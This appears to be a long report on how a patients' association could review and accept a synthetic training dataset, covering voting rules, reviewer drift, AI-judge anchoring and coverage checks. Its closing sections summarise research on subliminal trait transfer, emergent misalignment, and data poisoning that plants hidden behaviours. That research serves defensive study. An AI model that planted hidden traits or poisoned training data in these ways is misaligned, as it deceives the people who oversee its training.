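Members still need a rule for combining their verdicts on examples that stay contested. Suppose three members read an example and each independently objects with probability 0.3. The chance that at least one objects is $1 - 0.7^3$, or 66%. The chance that a majority objects is $3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3$, or 22%, and the chance that all three object is $0.3^3$, or 3%.

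These differences can decide whether a whole dataset passes. Suppose 1% of the association's examples are so bad that every reader objects, 5% are contested in the way just described, and nobody objects to the rest. The last column applies the earlier rule, which accepts a dataset if a sample of 226 examples contains no more than eight defects.

| An example is a defect if | Share of contested examples that count | Defect rate of the whole set | Chance that the set passes |
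|---|---|---|---|
| at least one of three readers objects | 66% | 4.3% | 36% |
| a majority objects | 22% | 2.1% | 95% |
| all three object | 3% | 1.1% | over 99% |

Every row uses the same examples and the same members. The association's members have to decide how many objections make a defect before they choose the acceptable and unacceptable rates, because a defect rate of 2% or 5% has no clear meaning until then.

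The strictest rule also counts every reader's mistaken objections. If each of three readers wrongly objects to 3% of good examples, at least one of them will object to nearly 9%, and a faultless set will almost always fail. But the strictest rule misses far fewer defects. If each reader overlooks 30% of defects, at least one of the three will catch 97%, while a majority will catch only 78%.

The voting rule should probably vary with the stakes. For answers about doses, one objection could be enough to send an example to a second panel, which then decides by majority. For tone, a majority of the first three reviewers is probably enough. Three readings of each of 226 examples take about eight and a half hours in total, excluding discussion.

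Members should also record their verdicts before they talk, and decide beforehand whether the first verdicts or the discussed ones count towards acceptance. Otherwise, people who want the set to pass can prolong a discussion until the others agree to drop a defect. Recording first can also help members judge independently. One Wikibench editor worried that less established editors might follow the "big guys" because everyone could see who had given which label.

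### Readers are a sample too

The probability of 0.3 could mean that every member is somewhat unsure, or that three members in ten would always object and the other seven never would. The arithmetic is the same if readers are chosen at random, but in the second case a majority vote overrules a lasting minority 78% of the time. Adding readers makes this worse, and with a large enough panel the minority would lose almost every vote.

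Smaller minorities may not be on the panel at all. If a minority makes up a tenth of the members, three random readers will include at least one of them only 27% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$. For a 95% chance, the panel would need 29 readers. Suppose that 10% of the examples contain wording that everyone in the minority finds insulting and nobody else notices. If one objection is enough to make an example a defect, about 2.7% of the examples will be defects. If a majority has to object, only about 0.3% will be, because at least two of the three readers would have to come from the minority.

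It also matters whether the same three people read every example. A fixed panel has a 73% chance of including no one from the minority. If the association instead draws three new readers for each of the 226 examples, about 61 examples will have at least one reader from the minority. Their objections will show up as a pattern of lone dissents, which someone can investigate.

The alternative is to choose readers for what they know. In Wikibench, one editor saw nothing wrong with adding a picture of a Southeast Asian coffee to an article, but changed their mind after reading a note from a Singaporean editor that the picture showed a company logo and broke copyright. A random panel could easily have missed this. But the Wikibench editors were volunteers, mostly people who checked edits every day, and they may care about different things from the wider membership. At the other extreme, Winiarek,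 Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, generated group chats with unwritten social norms and decided for themselves which ones were plausible. That may be adequate for testing whether models can pick up a norm, but it would be a poor way to check data meant to represent an actual group.

The association could reserve one of the three places for a member of the minority. This guarantees that a minority member reads every example, but under majority voting that reader still needs a second vote. If the other two readers are random members, there is only a 19% chance that at least one of them also belongs to the minority.

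### Should a minority have a veto?

A veto would solve that problem by letting an objection from the minority remove an example. The case for it is strongest when the harm falls mainly on the people objecting. For example, members with kidney disease may recognise that a standard piece of advice is dangerous for them, and it makes little sense for healthier members to outvote them. Vetoes also do less harm here than in politics, because a model can replace a rejected example in seconds, while blocking a law can leave a problem unsolved.

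However, removing an example also affects other people. If some members veto every frank answer about prognosis, the model learns only from what remains, and the members who want frank answers lose them. Several groups with vetoes could together remove most of what makes the set distinctive, leaving the cautious answers that any company's model would give. Someone also has to decide which groups get a veto. Patients and carers are an obvious division, but members also differ by age, religion and stage of illness, and few people can speak for everyone in any of those groups.

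A limited veto avoids some of this. The association could give it only to groups that a rule directly affects, and require two members of the group to object independently and give a reason. If each member wrongly objects to 3% of good examples, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly object to fewer than one good example in a thousand. A vetoed example would stay out of the training set while members discuss it. The association should also count vetoes separately from other defects, since a high number may mean that members want different things even though the model followed the rules well.

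### Standards change as people read

Readers' standards can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine experienced developers grade a model's attempts to pick out named people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Although grading required criteria, the developers had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) points out that many evaluation tools nevertheless make users state their criteria at the start.

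Some of this drift is learning, but some looks more like giving in. Two developers required every item on the model's list to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, both wanted to require it only of most items. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks to what extent such changes are genuine or just reactions to the outputs people happen to be looking at. A member who has read 40 answers that mention "sufferers" might stop noticing the word.

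Standards can rise as well. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied nearly 1.3 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They looked only at pairs of models that hadn't changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes saying that both answers were bad averaged 17% and rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose among voters whom the researchers could follow over time. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, people's choices between the two answers showed no trend. An acceptance rule relies on the kind of judgement that drifted, because members decide whether each example is good enough on its own. Their standards will probably change less in a few weeks than those of Arena's voters did in 15 months, but a review that runs for a year or is repeated every year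 could be affected.

This is a serious problem for the acceptance test, whose formula assumes that the number of defects in the set, $D$, is fixed before anyone draws the sample. If members call 2% of examples defects during the first half of their reading, then notice a new kind of fault and call 6% defects during the second half, they will find about nine defects in 226 examples. That suggests a rate of 4%, although neither standard they applied gives that rate.

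Regrading the first half makes the standard consistent, but members would then be choosing it after seeing the sample. If they have found nine defects and the limit is eight, they need to reinterpret only one rule for the set to pass. Even honest members might find the reinterpretation persuasive. The stated risks of accepting a bad set or rejecting a good one no longer apply, because they hold only if the results had no influence on what counts as a defect.

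### Revise on a pilot, freeze the rules, then sample again

The best reply is to let the rules change in one stage and hold them fixed in the next:

1. Members read and discuss a pilot batch, and rewrite any rules that turn out to be unclear.
2. The model regenerates the examples for the rules that changed.
3. The association freezes the rules, the voting method and the acceptance limit.
4. Members draw a fresh random sample that contains no pilot examples and judge it by the frozen rules.

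Some projects already do parts of this. Chomphooyod and colleagues had annotators check a pilot of 120 examples per country before the final review, and PolicyCraft locked the wording of the rules during the final vote. A pilot of 120 examples would give the association five per rule. With three readers per example, it would take four and a half hours of reading. If a rule causes trouble in a quarter of its examples, a random sample of five has a 76% chance of including at least one troublesome example. If it causes trouble in a tenth, the chance is 41%.

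The pilot can use cases likely to cause disagreement instead of a random sample, because nobody will use it to estimate a defect rate. The Botender system generates such cases by looking for wording in a community's instructions that is ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unintended effects. In a test with 90 people, most thought these cases revealed more ways to improve the instructions than ordinary test cases did. Six groups on Discord, a chat platform, then used the system for five days to design their own bots, and often revised their instructions after seeing the generated cases. The study measured whether people found the cases useful, but didn't test whether the revised bots behaved better.

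Revision tends to make a set of rules longer. *ValiAssist* (2026), a study of instructors checking AI feedback on programming, warns that criteria accumulate and may overlap or conflict. If the association's 24 rules grow to 30, the pairs that could conflict rise from 276 to 435. One of the PolicyCraft instructors wanted students to combine similar rules before the final vote, and the association could set aside time for that before it freezes anything.

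Members may still be learning what they want after the rules are frozen. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, and compare them to law, where new cases keep raising new questions. Members will probably find something in the final sample that no rule covers. They should note it for the next version and judge the current sample by the frozen text. The only exception should be that if an answer could seriously hurt someone, the association holds back the set even if it passes. The association can write this exception into the procedure beforehand.

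Freezing the text also doesn't stop readers from becoming stricter or more lenient. Members can detect this by adding to each review some unmarked examples whose verdicts are already agreed. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) similarly measured how far standards had shifted between two rounds by having people rate control ideas again. On Chatbot Arena, "both are bad" votes for individual models rose by an average of 1.4 points a month, or 0.2 once Chen and colleagues subtracted the change on pairs involving other models. They caution that platforms shouldn't remove all drift, because people's needs may really have grown. A patients' association might have good reason to expect more of a model next year than it does now, but it should make that change by voting on the rules.

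If a community rewrites its rules after every failed sample, a bad dataset gets repeated chances to pass, much as it does when the community keeps drawing new samples. The association can reduce this risk by limiting the number of rounds in advance. It should also publish the reason for each rule change before drawing the next sample, and keep the new wording even if that sample fails.

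## What reviewers see, and faults that no single example shows

Every method so far ends with a member looking at an example on a screen, and the design of the screen can change the verdict. For the association, a workable screen would show the message and the model's answer beside the rule that produced them, with the other 23 rules a click away. The reader would choose one of four verdicts:

- The answer fits the rules.
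- It breaks a rule, and the reader marks which one.
- The rule is unclear for this case.
- The reader can't judge, perhaps because the answer concerns a drug they know nothing about.

The reader could also mark a verdict as low-confidence, as in Wikibench, and add a short note.

The association has to decide beforehand how to count the last two verdicts. An example should go to another reader if the first chooses "Can't judge" or presses a button to skip distressing material. If the association dropped these examples instead, the sample would no longer be random, and the dropped ones are probably worse than average. When the limit is eight defects in 226, a few skipped examples could change the result. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people checking facts a similar pair of options, but asked them to avoid both and scored "Can't confidently assess"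 as a wrong answer. That makes sense in a test of accuracy, but the association would rather have readers report when they can't judge an example.

Requiring anyone who reports a defect to write a better answer could lead reviewers to miss more defects. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a similar requirement on 2,784 people, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports on greenhouse-gas emissions. Some participants had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They missed more errors than the others but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66%). Rewriting should be optional for the association's reviewers, because a missed defect usually does the association more harm than a false alarm.

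The same experiment suggests that putting the rule on the screen doesn't achieve much by itself. Participants had the definitions they needed at the bottom of every page. They caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions. Most of the defects that worry the association are of the second kind.

Few published studies seem to have tested review screens with people who read with difficulty or in another language. Audio and translation would let more members take part, but the software can correct the faults that members are supposed to find. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), which describes a review system for AI-made video ads, reports that many speech-to-text models transcribe a mispronounced word as the word in the script, which hides the error. A translation program might likewise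 turn "sufferers" into a neutral word. Members could probably use a translation to judge what an answer advises, but someone who reads the original language should judge its tone.

### Should members see the AI judge's verdict?

When a judge has already rated every example, showing reviewers its verdicts can sway their answers without saving them time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 410 paid annotators. In the main part, annotators labelled quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccines, using themes that community workers had written. Without help, a majority of five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, the share rose to between 81% and 87%, even if they were told that the labels came from an AI. They were no faster than the unaided annotators,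 but they felt more confident. The theme "basing decisions on data" was applied to four of the 200 quotes without help, and to 19 when annotators saw GPT-4's labels.

This would undermine the correction methods for AI judges, which rely on members' ratings to reveal the judge's errors. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when they compared its labels with those of unaided annotators, and 0.79 when they compared the same labels with those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues caution that people with ties to the community might be less influenced by the suggestions than paid annotators, but they didn't test this.

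Hiding the verdicts has a drawback too, because people miss faults. One of Agarwaal and colleagues' reviewers judged the same ads twice, two weeks apart. This reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with the AI judges' findings on screen, and in 19% without them. Some of that gap may come from over-trust, and some from real faults that are hard to spot unaided. The researchers can't tell how much each contributed, because nobody had independently labelled those scenes. In a separate blind test, only 46% of the product judge's flags were right, yet reviewers accepted 75% of its findings in the main review, though faults were probably more common there.

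A threefold difference could easily decide whether a set passes the association's acceptance test. The set would pass if members working unaided found four or five defects in 226 examples, but fail if they found 14 with the judge's help.

A reasonable compromise is for members to record one verdict before seeing the judge's objection and another after. The association would keep both, and where they differ, a third person who hasn't seen the judge's view could settle the matter. As with verdicts before and after discussion, the association has to decide in advance which ones count towards acceptance. Only the first verdicts should be used to estimate the judge's accuracy.

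The information on screen at the second step also matters. Jain and colleagues gave people different kinds of help with checking 280 AI-written sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Search results and quoted evidence, without a verdict, raised accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences that the AI had judged correctly. On those it had misjudged, accuracy was 64% with the evidence and about 62% without, which is no real difference. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but made people do worse than unaided when it was wrong. The benefit of evidence alone disappeared once people had more practice. The association could similarly show the relevant passage of the package leaflet with every example about doses, so that its presence doesn't hint at a fault.

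The system for testing AI applications described in *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) uses a lighter precaution. It shows reviewers the AI's suggested label, but they have to choose a label themselves instead of just approving or rejecting the suggestion. That seems unlikely to be enough, because Schroeder and colleagues' annotators also chose their own labels in the versions that listed the suggestions as text.

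*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes that people decide what information matters before any AI is involved, and then use the AI only to check whether each answer contains it. The association's members could list what every answer about a missed tablet must include, and a model could check all such answers for those points. This is a promising way to catch omissions, which readers and AI judges both tend to overlook.

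### Fatigue and batch size

When the AI findings were hidden, the reviewer who saw the ads twice also marked fewer faults as the review went on. They marked a product fault in 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, while their median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings on screen, the same reviewer had marked 61%, 50% and 59% of scenes in those three groups, so the later ads weren't obviously better. This is only one person, but the decline is large.

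In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three native Setswana speakers as they labelled the sentiment of tweets in seven batches of 500. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which suggests they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Working speed didn't explain the decline.

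Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three people labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. But the later batches took weeks and overlapped with student deadlines, so long gaps may just mean that people were tired or distracted. All the batches were the same size, so the study can't show what size would be best.

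The association could start with half-hour sessions of about 40 examples and have everyone assigned the same example read it in the same week. Six sessions would cover all 226 examples once. The order should be random, so that no rule always comes last.

Repeating some examples without telling readers can show how consistent each reader is. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators each labelled 80 items twice without knowing it. One gave the same label both times for 61 items, and the other did so for 67. Those labels were partly about whether the writing was annoying, so verdicts on doses should be more consistent. Twenty repeats would add 15 minutes per reader.

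### When every example passes and the set is still bad

Agarwaal and colleagues' reviewers watch a whole ad before they judge its scenes, because they can't spot a repeated scene by looking at each one alone. The association has the same problem with 12,000 examples. All 500 answers about doses might be correct but follow one of three templates, such as a line of sympathy followed by a referral to the pharmacist and an offer of more help. The dataset might have no messages from anyone who is pregnant, and every sender who mentions being born abroad might have misunderstood the instructions. Reviewers would still pass each answer on its own, so the defect rate would be zero.

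Someone who read 60 of these answers in a row would probably notice the templates, but a sample of 226 contains only nine or ten examples per rule. If eight members share the reading, each sees about one per rule. The random order that protects against fatigue also makes repetition harder to see.

Missing situations are even harder to notice, because nothing on the screen points to them. Members can check only for situations they have thought of, and they can estimate how common each one is from a random sample, as they would with defects. To find one-sided roles, they could count how often people from each group are shown needing help and how often they are shown giving it.

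Some repetition is intentional, so people have to decide whether the repetition a program counts is a fault. The association may want every answer about doses to name the pharmacist. *Visualizing Linguistic Diversity of Text Datasets Synthesized by Large Language Models* (Reif, Kahng and Petridis, 2023) describes a set of music requests that contained "best music from the 90s" and "best music from the 70s". The user wanted more of these near-copies, to cover every decade.

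### How to measure repetition and coverage

Reif and colleagues built LinguisticLens, an early tool for finding repetition in generated text. They had noticed that models often copy the grammar of their seed examples, which is harmless once but a serious fault across a large part of a dataset. The tool scores the similarity of two examples, $a$ and $b$, as

$$s(a,b) = \frac{\text{number of short sequences that } a \text{ and } b \text{ share}}{\text{number of words in the longer example}}$$

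The sequences are one to three items long, and the items can be words or parts of speech. For example, "Can I take my tablet after lunch?" and "Can I use my inhaler before bed?" share only three of their seven words, but they have the same seven parts of speech in the same order.

The program then groups similar examples into clusters and labels each cluster with the pattern its examples share, such as "music you can [verb] to". Encoders, which place texts with similar meanings near each other, were less useful for this because they mix grammar with meaning. They can place two messages built on the same template far apart if one is about tablets and the other about parking permits.

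Once a program has assigned each example to a template, the association can calculate the effective number of templates. If $p_i$ is the share of examples that follow template $i$, this is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Three equally common templates give a result of 3. If 400 of a rule's 500 examples follow one template and each of the other 100 has its own, the result is about 1.6, even though the rule has 101 templates.

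Measuring coverage requires something to compare the set with. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) used real conversations from maths tutoring and emotional support. The researchers described each tutoring conversation by features such as how long the student stayed confused and how often the tutor gave hints, then measured how much of the real range the generated conversations covered. Real conversations they set aside scored 0.96 out of 1. Conversations that GPT-5.6 Terra wrote from examples and scenarios scored 0.09, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's scored 0.00.

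Those scores may overstate the gap. On a looser measure, which used more generated conversations and ignored surface features such as message length, Gemini's conversations covered 67% of the real ones. Both measures still show large gaps. When a separate model planned a varied sequence of moves before Gemini wrote the words, the scores rose to 0.59 on the stricter measure and 89% on the looser one. Asthana and colleagues point out that filtering can't do this, because it only chooses among existing conversations.

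The association could make a similar comparison with real questions from its helpline or forum, if members agree to that use.

### Tools that show the whole collection

With an overview, people find faults that they missed by reading. *Texture* (Epperson, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that puts charts of a dataset's features beside the texts, along with a map that places similar texts close together. Ten people, mostly researchers, each brought a dataset they had already analysed. In the first session they used their usual methods, and eight looked at a few examples, often just the first rows.

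In the second session, participants used Texture. One found that a single Reddit post made up almost a third of the 15,000 posts on screen. Another found that about 30% of a set of training prompts were near-duplicates with the same opening. A second look at the data might have helped even without Texture, and the study had no comparison group to test this. But both participants had worked with their data before the study and missed these faults.

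Gaps in a dataset are harder to see than clumps of similar texts. Yeh, Ren and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners for *Exploring Empty Spaces*, and one asked, "How do you know what's missing?" Their tool, Amplio, also maps the texts, and it helps users generate new ones to fill thin or empty regions. The researchers tested it with 18 professional red teamers at Apple, whose job is to find prompts that make models misbehave. In about 24 minutes each, the red teamers generated a total of 1,218 new prompts, and they rated the tool 4.67 out of 5 for ease of use.

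The study didn't measure whether the new prompts exposed more failures in a model. An empty region on a map also may not be a gap in the dataset, since there may be no sensible question that falls between one about missed tablets and one about parking permits.

*NeMo-Inspector* (Gitman, Gitman and Bakhturina, 2025) describes a more mundane tool that might help the association most. It sorts, filters, labels and edits examples in bulk. While reading some generated maths problems, Gitman and colleagues noticed that a few contained two question marks, which left it unclear what to answer. They could then find every such problem at once. Similarly, a member who objects to "sufferers" in one answer could find every use of the word across all 12,000 answers.

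Gitman and colleagues report that cleaning cut the share of poor problems from 47% to 20%. They estimated both figures from ten problems of each type that a model had answered wrongly, so neither describes the whole dataset.

These tools were mainly for practitioners and analysts, and none of the four papers reports a test with lay members of a community. The participants in Texture's study all knew how to program, LinguisticLens works best on texts of fewer than ten words, and the paper on NeMo-Inspector has no user study, so it is unclear whether the association's members could use such maps without help. Sorting texts into named categories seems more realistic. Schroeder and colleagues used 20 theme labels under seven headings, which the community workers in New York had written and already applied to quotes from the conversations.

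### A grid of rules and situations

The association could do something similar with a grid. Members list perhaps 12 situations in which people ask for help, before they look at the generated examples, so that the model's idea of what matters doesn't limit theirs. A program then assigns each example to its main situation and counts the examples for each rule. With 24 rules, the grid has 288 cells, and an even spread would put about 42 examples in each. Part of it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

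| Rule | Missed tablet | New symptom | Travel | Writing for someone else | Pregnancy | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tell a member to change a dose | 310 | 62 | 71 | 41 | 0 | 16 |
| Treat members as the experts on their own bodies | 12 | 388 | 9 | 0 | 23 | 68 |
| Do not frighten people | 35 | 297 | 18 | 52 | 44 | 54 |
| Say plainly when a symptom needs same-day care | 0 | 431 | 27 | 19 | 0 | 23 |

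The two zeros under pregnancy are alarming, because pregnant members are likely to ask about their doses and may need urgent care. Whether the zero for missed tablets under same-day care is a problem depends on the drug. The zero in the second row raises a question about the rule itself. If a daughter writes about her father's pain, which of them is the expert on his body? Members should settle that before anyone generates more examples.

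Other empty cells will be combinations that make no sense, and members can cross them out. Some will be empty only because examples were mislabelled, so before ordering new examples, someone should search the set for obvious words such as "pregnant".

Full cells also need checking, since 310 answers about missed tablets could all be versions of one answer. Members could click on a cell to open two random examples from it. If 60 cells are empty, opening two from each of the others gives 456 examples, which would take nearly six hours to read properly. Skimming only the senders' messages, at ten seconds each, would take about an hour and a quarter and would show whether the program had sorted them sensibly. As with flagged examples, members should keep these results separate from the acceptance sample or weight them.

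The association can also set limits for the whole collection before it sees the counts. It might require at least ten examples in every cell that members consider essential, and cap each template at a fifth of a rule's examples unless members have approved the repetition. A program can check both limits across all 12,000 examples, which avoids sampling error, but it will sometimes mislabel an example. A collection that fails needs new examples for the missing situations, and members then have to sample those too.

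## Does approving the examples control what the model learns?

Suppose the association's dataset passes its acceptance rule and the limits on the whole collection. Members now know roughly how many examples they would object to, but their goal was a model that behaves well. On one view, approving data is the best way for a community to influence a model, because the community can rarely change anything else about how the model is trained. Another view is that text can pass review and still train behaviour that nobody approved.

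*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* supports the first view. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about dispatchers who send out trading ships according to a charter of rules. They fine-tuned it on 8,192 dispatch decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In later tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that put profit first, it did so 13% of the time.

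The same result should worry the association, which called a 2% defect rate acceptable. The comparison is slightly unfair because the other 98% of the dispatch examples did not train the model to prefer the charter to profit, while most of the association's examples should support its rules. But if only a few examples distinguish a rule from a pattern that is easier to learn, a few defects among them could determine what the model learns.

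### Cleaner data, weaker classifiers

In *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) tested whether audit scores predict how useful synthetic data is in training. They used two existing datasets in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba: MasakhaNEWS, for sorting news by topic, and AfriSenti, for labelling sentiment. For each of the eight combinations of language and task, a model generated candidates from 64 original examples, and five selection methods each kept 64 candidates. The researchers then trained the same small classifier on the originals plus each selection.

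An AI judge decided whether each candidate's label was correct and rated its quality. Programs checked for text leaked from the test data, for variety, and for shortcuts such as a word that gives away the label. They also checked whether changing the topic or sentiment of an example changed its label as it should.

| How the method chose its 64 examples | Labels the judge accepted | Trained classifier's score |
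|---|---|---|
| First 64 generated | 77% | 0.167 |
| Highest judged quality | 89% | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and variety combined | 87% | 0.128 |
| Audit limits, then a random choice | 84% | 0.133 |
| Audit limits, then a combined audit score | 90% | 0.163 |

*Averages over the eight combinations. The classifier's score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight.*

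All four audited selections had more correct labels than the first 64 candidates, but three of them trained a worse classifier. The rank correlation between label correctness and the classifier's score, calculated within each of the eight combinations, averaged 0.04, or almost no relationship. It was 0.90 for Hausa sentiment but negative in four combinations. Ha Xuan and colleagues suspect that strict methods threw out examples the classifier needed. The largest loss was in Amharic news, and only a third of Amharic candidates had passed the check on changed labels, compared with more than half in the other languages.

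This is fairly weak evidence about the association's problem. The researchers ran each comparison once, the classifiers were poor, and in three combinations nearly every selection gave the same score. In the other five, the correlation rose to 0.50. The classifiers also sorted text, which is quite different from following rules of conduct.

The audit was automatic, and no speakers of the four languages checked the examples. The study therefore shows that an automatic audit can fail to predict how useful examples are, but it doesn't show whether speakers' judgments would predict it better. Ha Xuan and colleagues call for speakers to review such data before anyone deploys it.

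### The same behaviour can teach different lessons

Before building the ethical-advice dataset described earlier, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts that closely resembled their test dilemmas. They used an AI judge to keep only transcripts in which the model did not misbehave. This training reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. The best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

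A reviewer who checked only whether the model behaved properly would have approved both datasets, but the better one was more likely to include the reasons for the behaviour.

The ethical-advice dataset improved the test score as much as a dataset of test-like transcripts 28 times its size, and did better on a broader automated assessment. Training on the test-like transcripts improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour on broader assessments of that kind. These results come from one company's models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organisations may get different results. Still, members could reasonably prefer answers that explain why a dose change needs a pharmacist over answers that only refuse.

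Approved examples can also fit more than one lesson. In the dispatch experiment, a second model was first trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers. After fine-tuning on the same 8,192 ambiguous examples, it chose profit 92% of the time. If all the association's answers about doses decline to advise and name the pharmacist, the model might learn the intended rule, or it might learn to turn away every question about medicines. Including answers that repeat the leaflet's advice on missed tablets would contradict the second lesson. For each rule, members could write down a likely wrong lesson and check that some examples contradict it.

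Training a model on examples of some rules also doesn't ensure that it will follow the others. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on examples of only five of the charter's seven clauses. One model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, although it had also been trained on documents about all seven. Without those documents, the figure was 19%.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

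In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated and extended the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal or politician.
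2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers or chess moves.
3. A program removes malformed output, and the researchers keep 10,000 sequences.
4. They train a "student", which started as a copy of the same model, on those sequences and ask for its favourite.

A control student was trained on sequences from a teacher with no such instruction. In one case, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of the Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%. Human reviewers would have had little chance of noticing anything in the sequences. Even a simple program trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

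The effect also occurs with ordinary answers to instructions, which are much closer to the association's data than random numbers are. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

But subliminal learning is unreliable. van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one of their three models, and some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead, and only at some add-on sizes. It also depended on the instructions the model saw before each conversation. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves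 in 9% of answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% when those instructions were the same in training and testing, and in 13% when the researchers removed them for the test.

These limits are only partly reassuring. A small organisation may well choose LoRA for its low cost and would probably keep the same standing instructions after training. Since members can't find such traits by reading the examples, they should ask which model generated the data and what other instructions or training it had received.

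A developer could also use several models to generate the examples. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) found in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* that models trained on answers from several sources predicted human writing better than those trained on answers from one. They didn't test whether mixing sources weakens hidden traits.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow kind of bad data. Betley and colleagues first reported it after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o generated 6,000 questions for each subject and answered every question three ways: correctly, obviously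 wrongly and subtly wrongly.

Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects led to misbehaviour on 44 test questions meant to reveal it. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. Training on the correct answers didn't cause misbehaviour, which is good evidence that the quality of the examples matters.

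An acceptance rule should catch most sets as bad as those. When the OpenAI researchers mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. Even if readers noticed only three in ten of those wrong answers, such a set would have only about a 1% chance of passing the 226-reading rule. However, an internal pattern associated with toxic characters became more active in the model when just 5% of the data was bad, while the behavioural tests still showed nothing. The researchers warn that 25% isn't a safe lower limit.

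The effect varies a lot between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two became misaligned in both of their training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Bad advice seems to affect small models more readily than insecure code does. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on wrong career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned.

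Features that reviewers would probably ignore also affect what the model learns. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports large drops in misalignment after changing data from an advice format to a coding format, or the reverse, while keeping the content. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that human-written web documents about villains and domination didn't reliably cause misalignment, but synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the damage almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers.

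Harmless data can weaken a model's existing safeguards too. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned models on answers to ordinary questions and found that this could make them more likely to answer harmful questions, whether people or models had written the training answers.

Deliberate sabotage is a separate risk. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that a small, fixed number of malicious documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, however large the training set. A random sample will rarely include any of these documents, so the association also needs to control who can add or change examples.

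### What review can still do

These results limit what members can conclude from approving the examples, but the ordinary reasons for review still hold. Training on a misread rule would probably teach the model the misreading directly, and members can usually catch the error with 16 readings and fix it before anyone pays for training.

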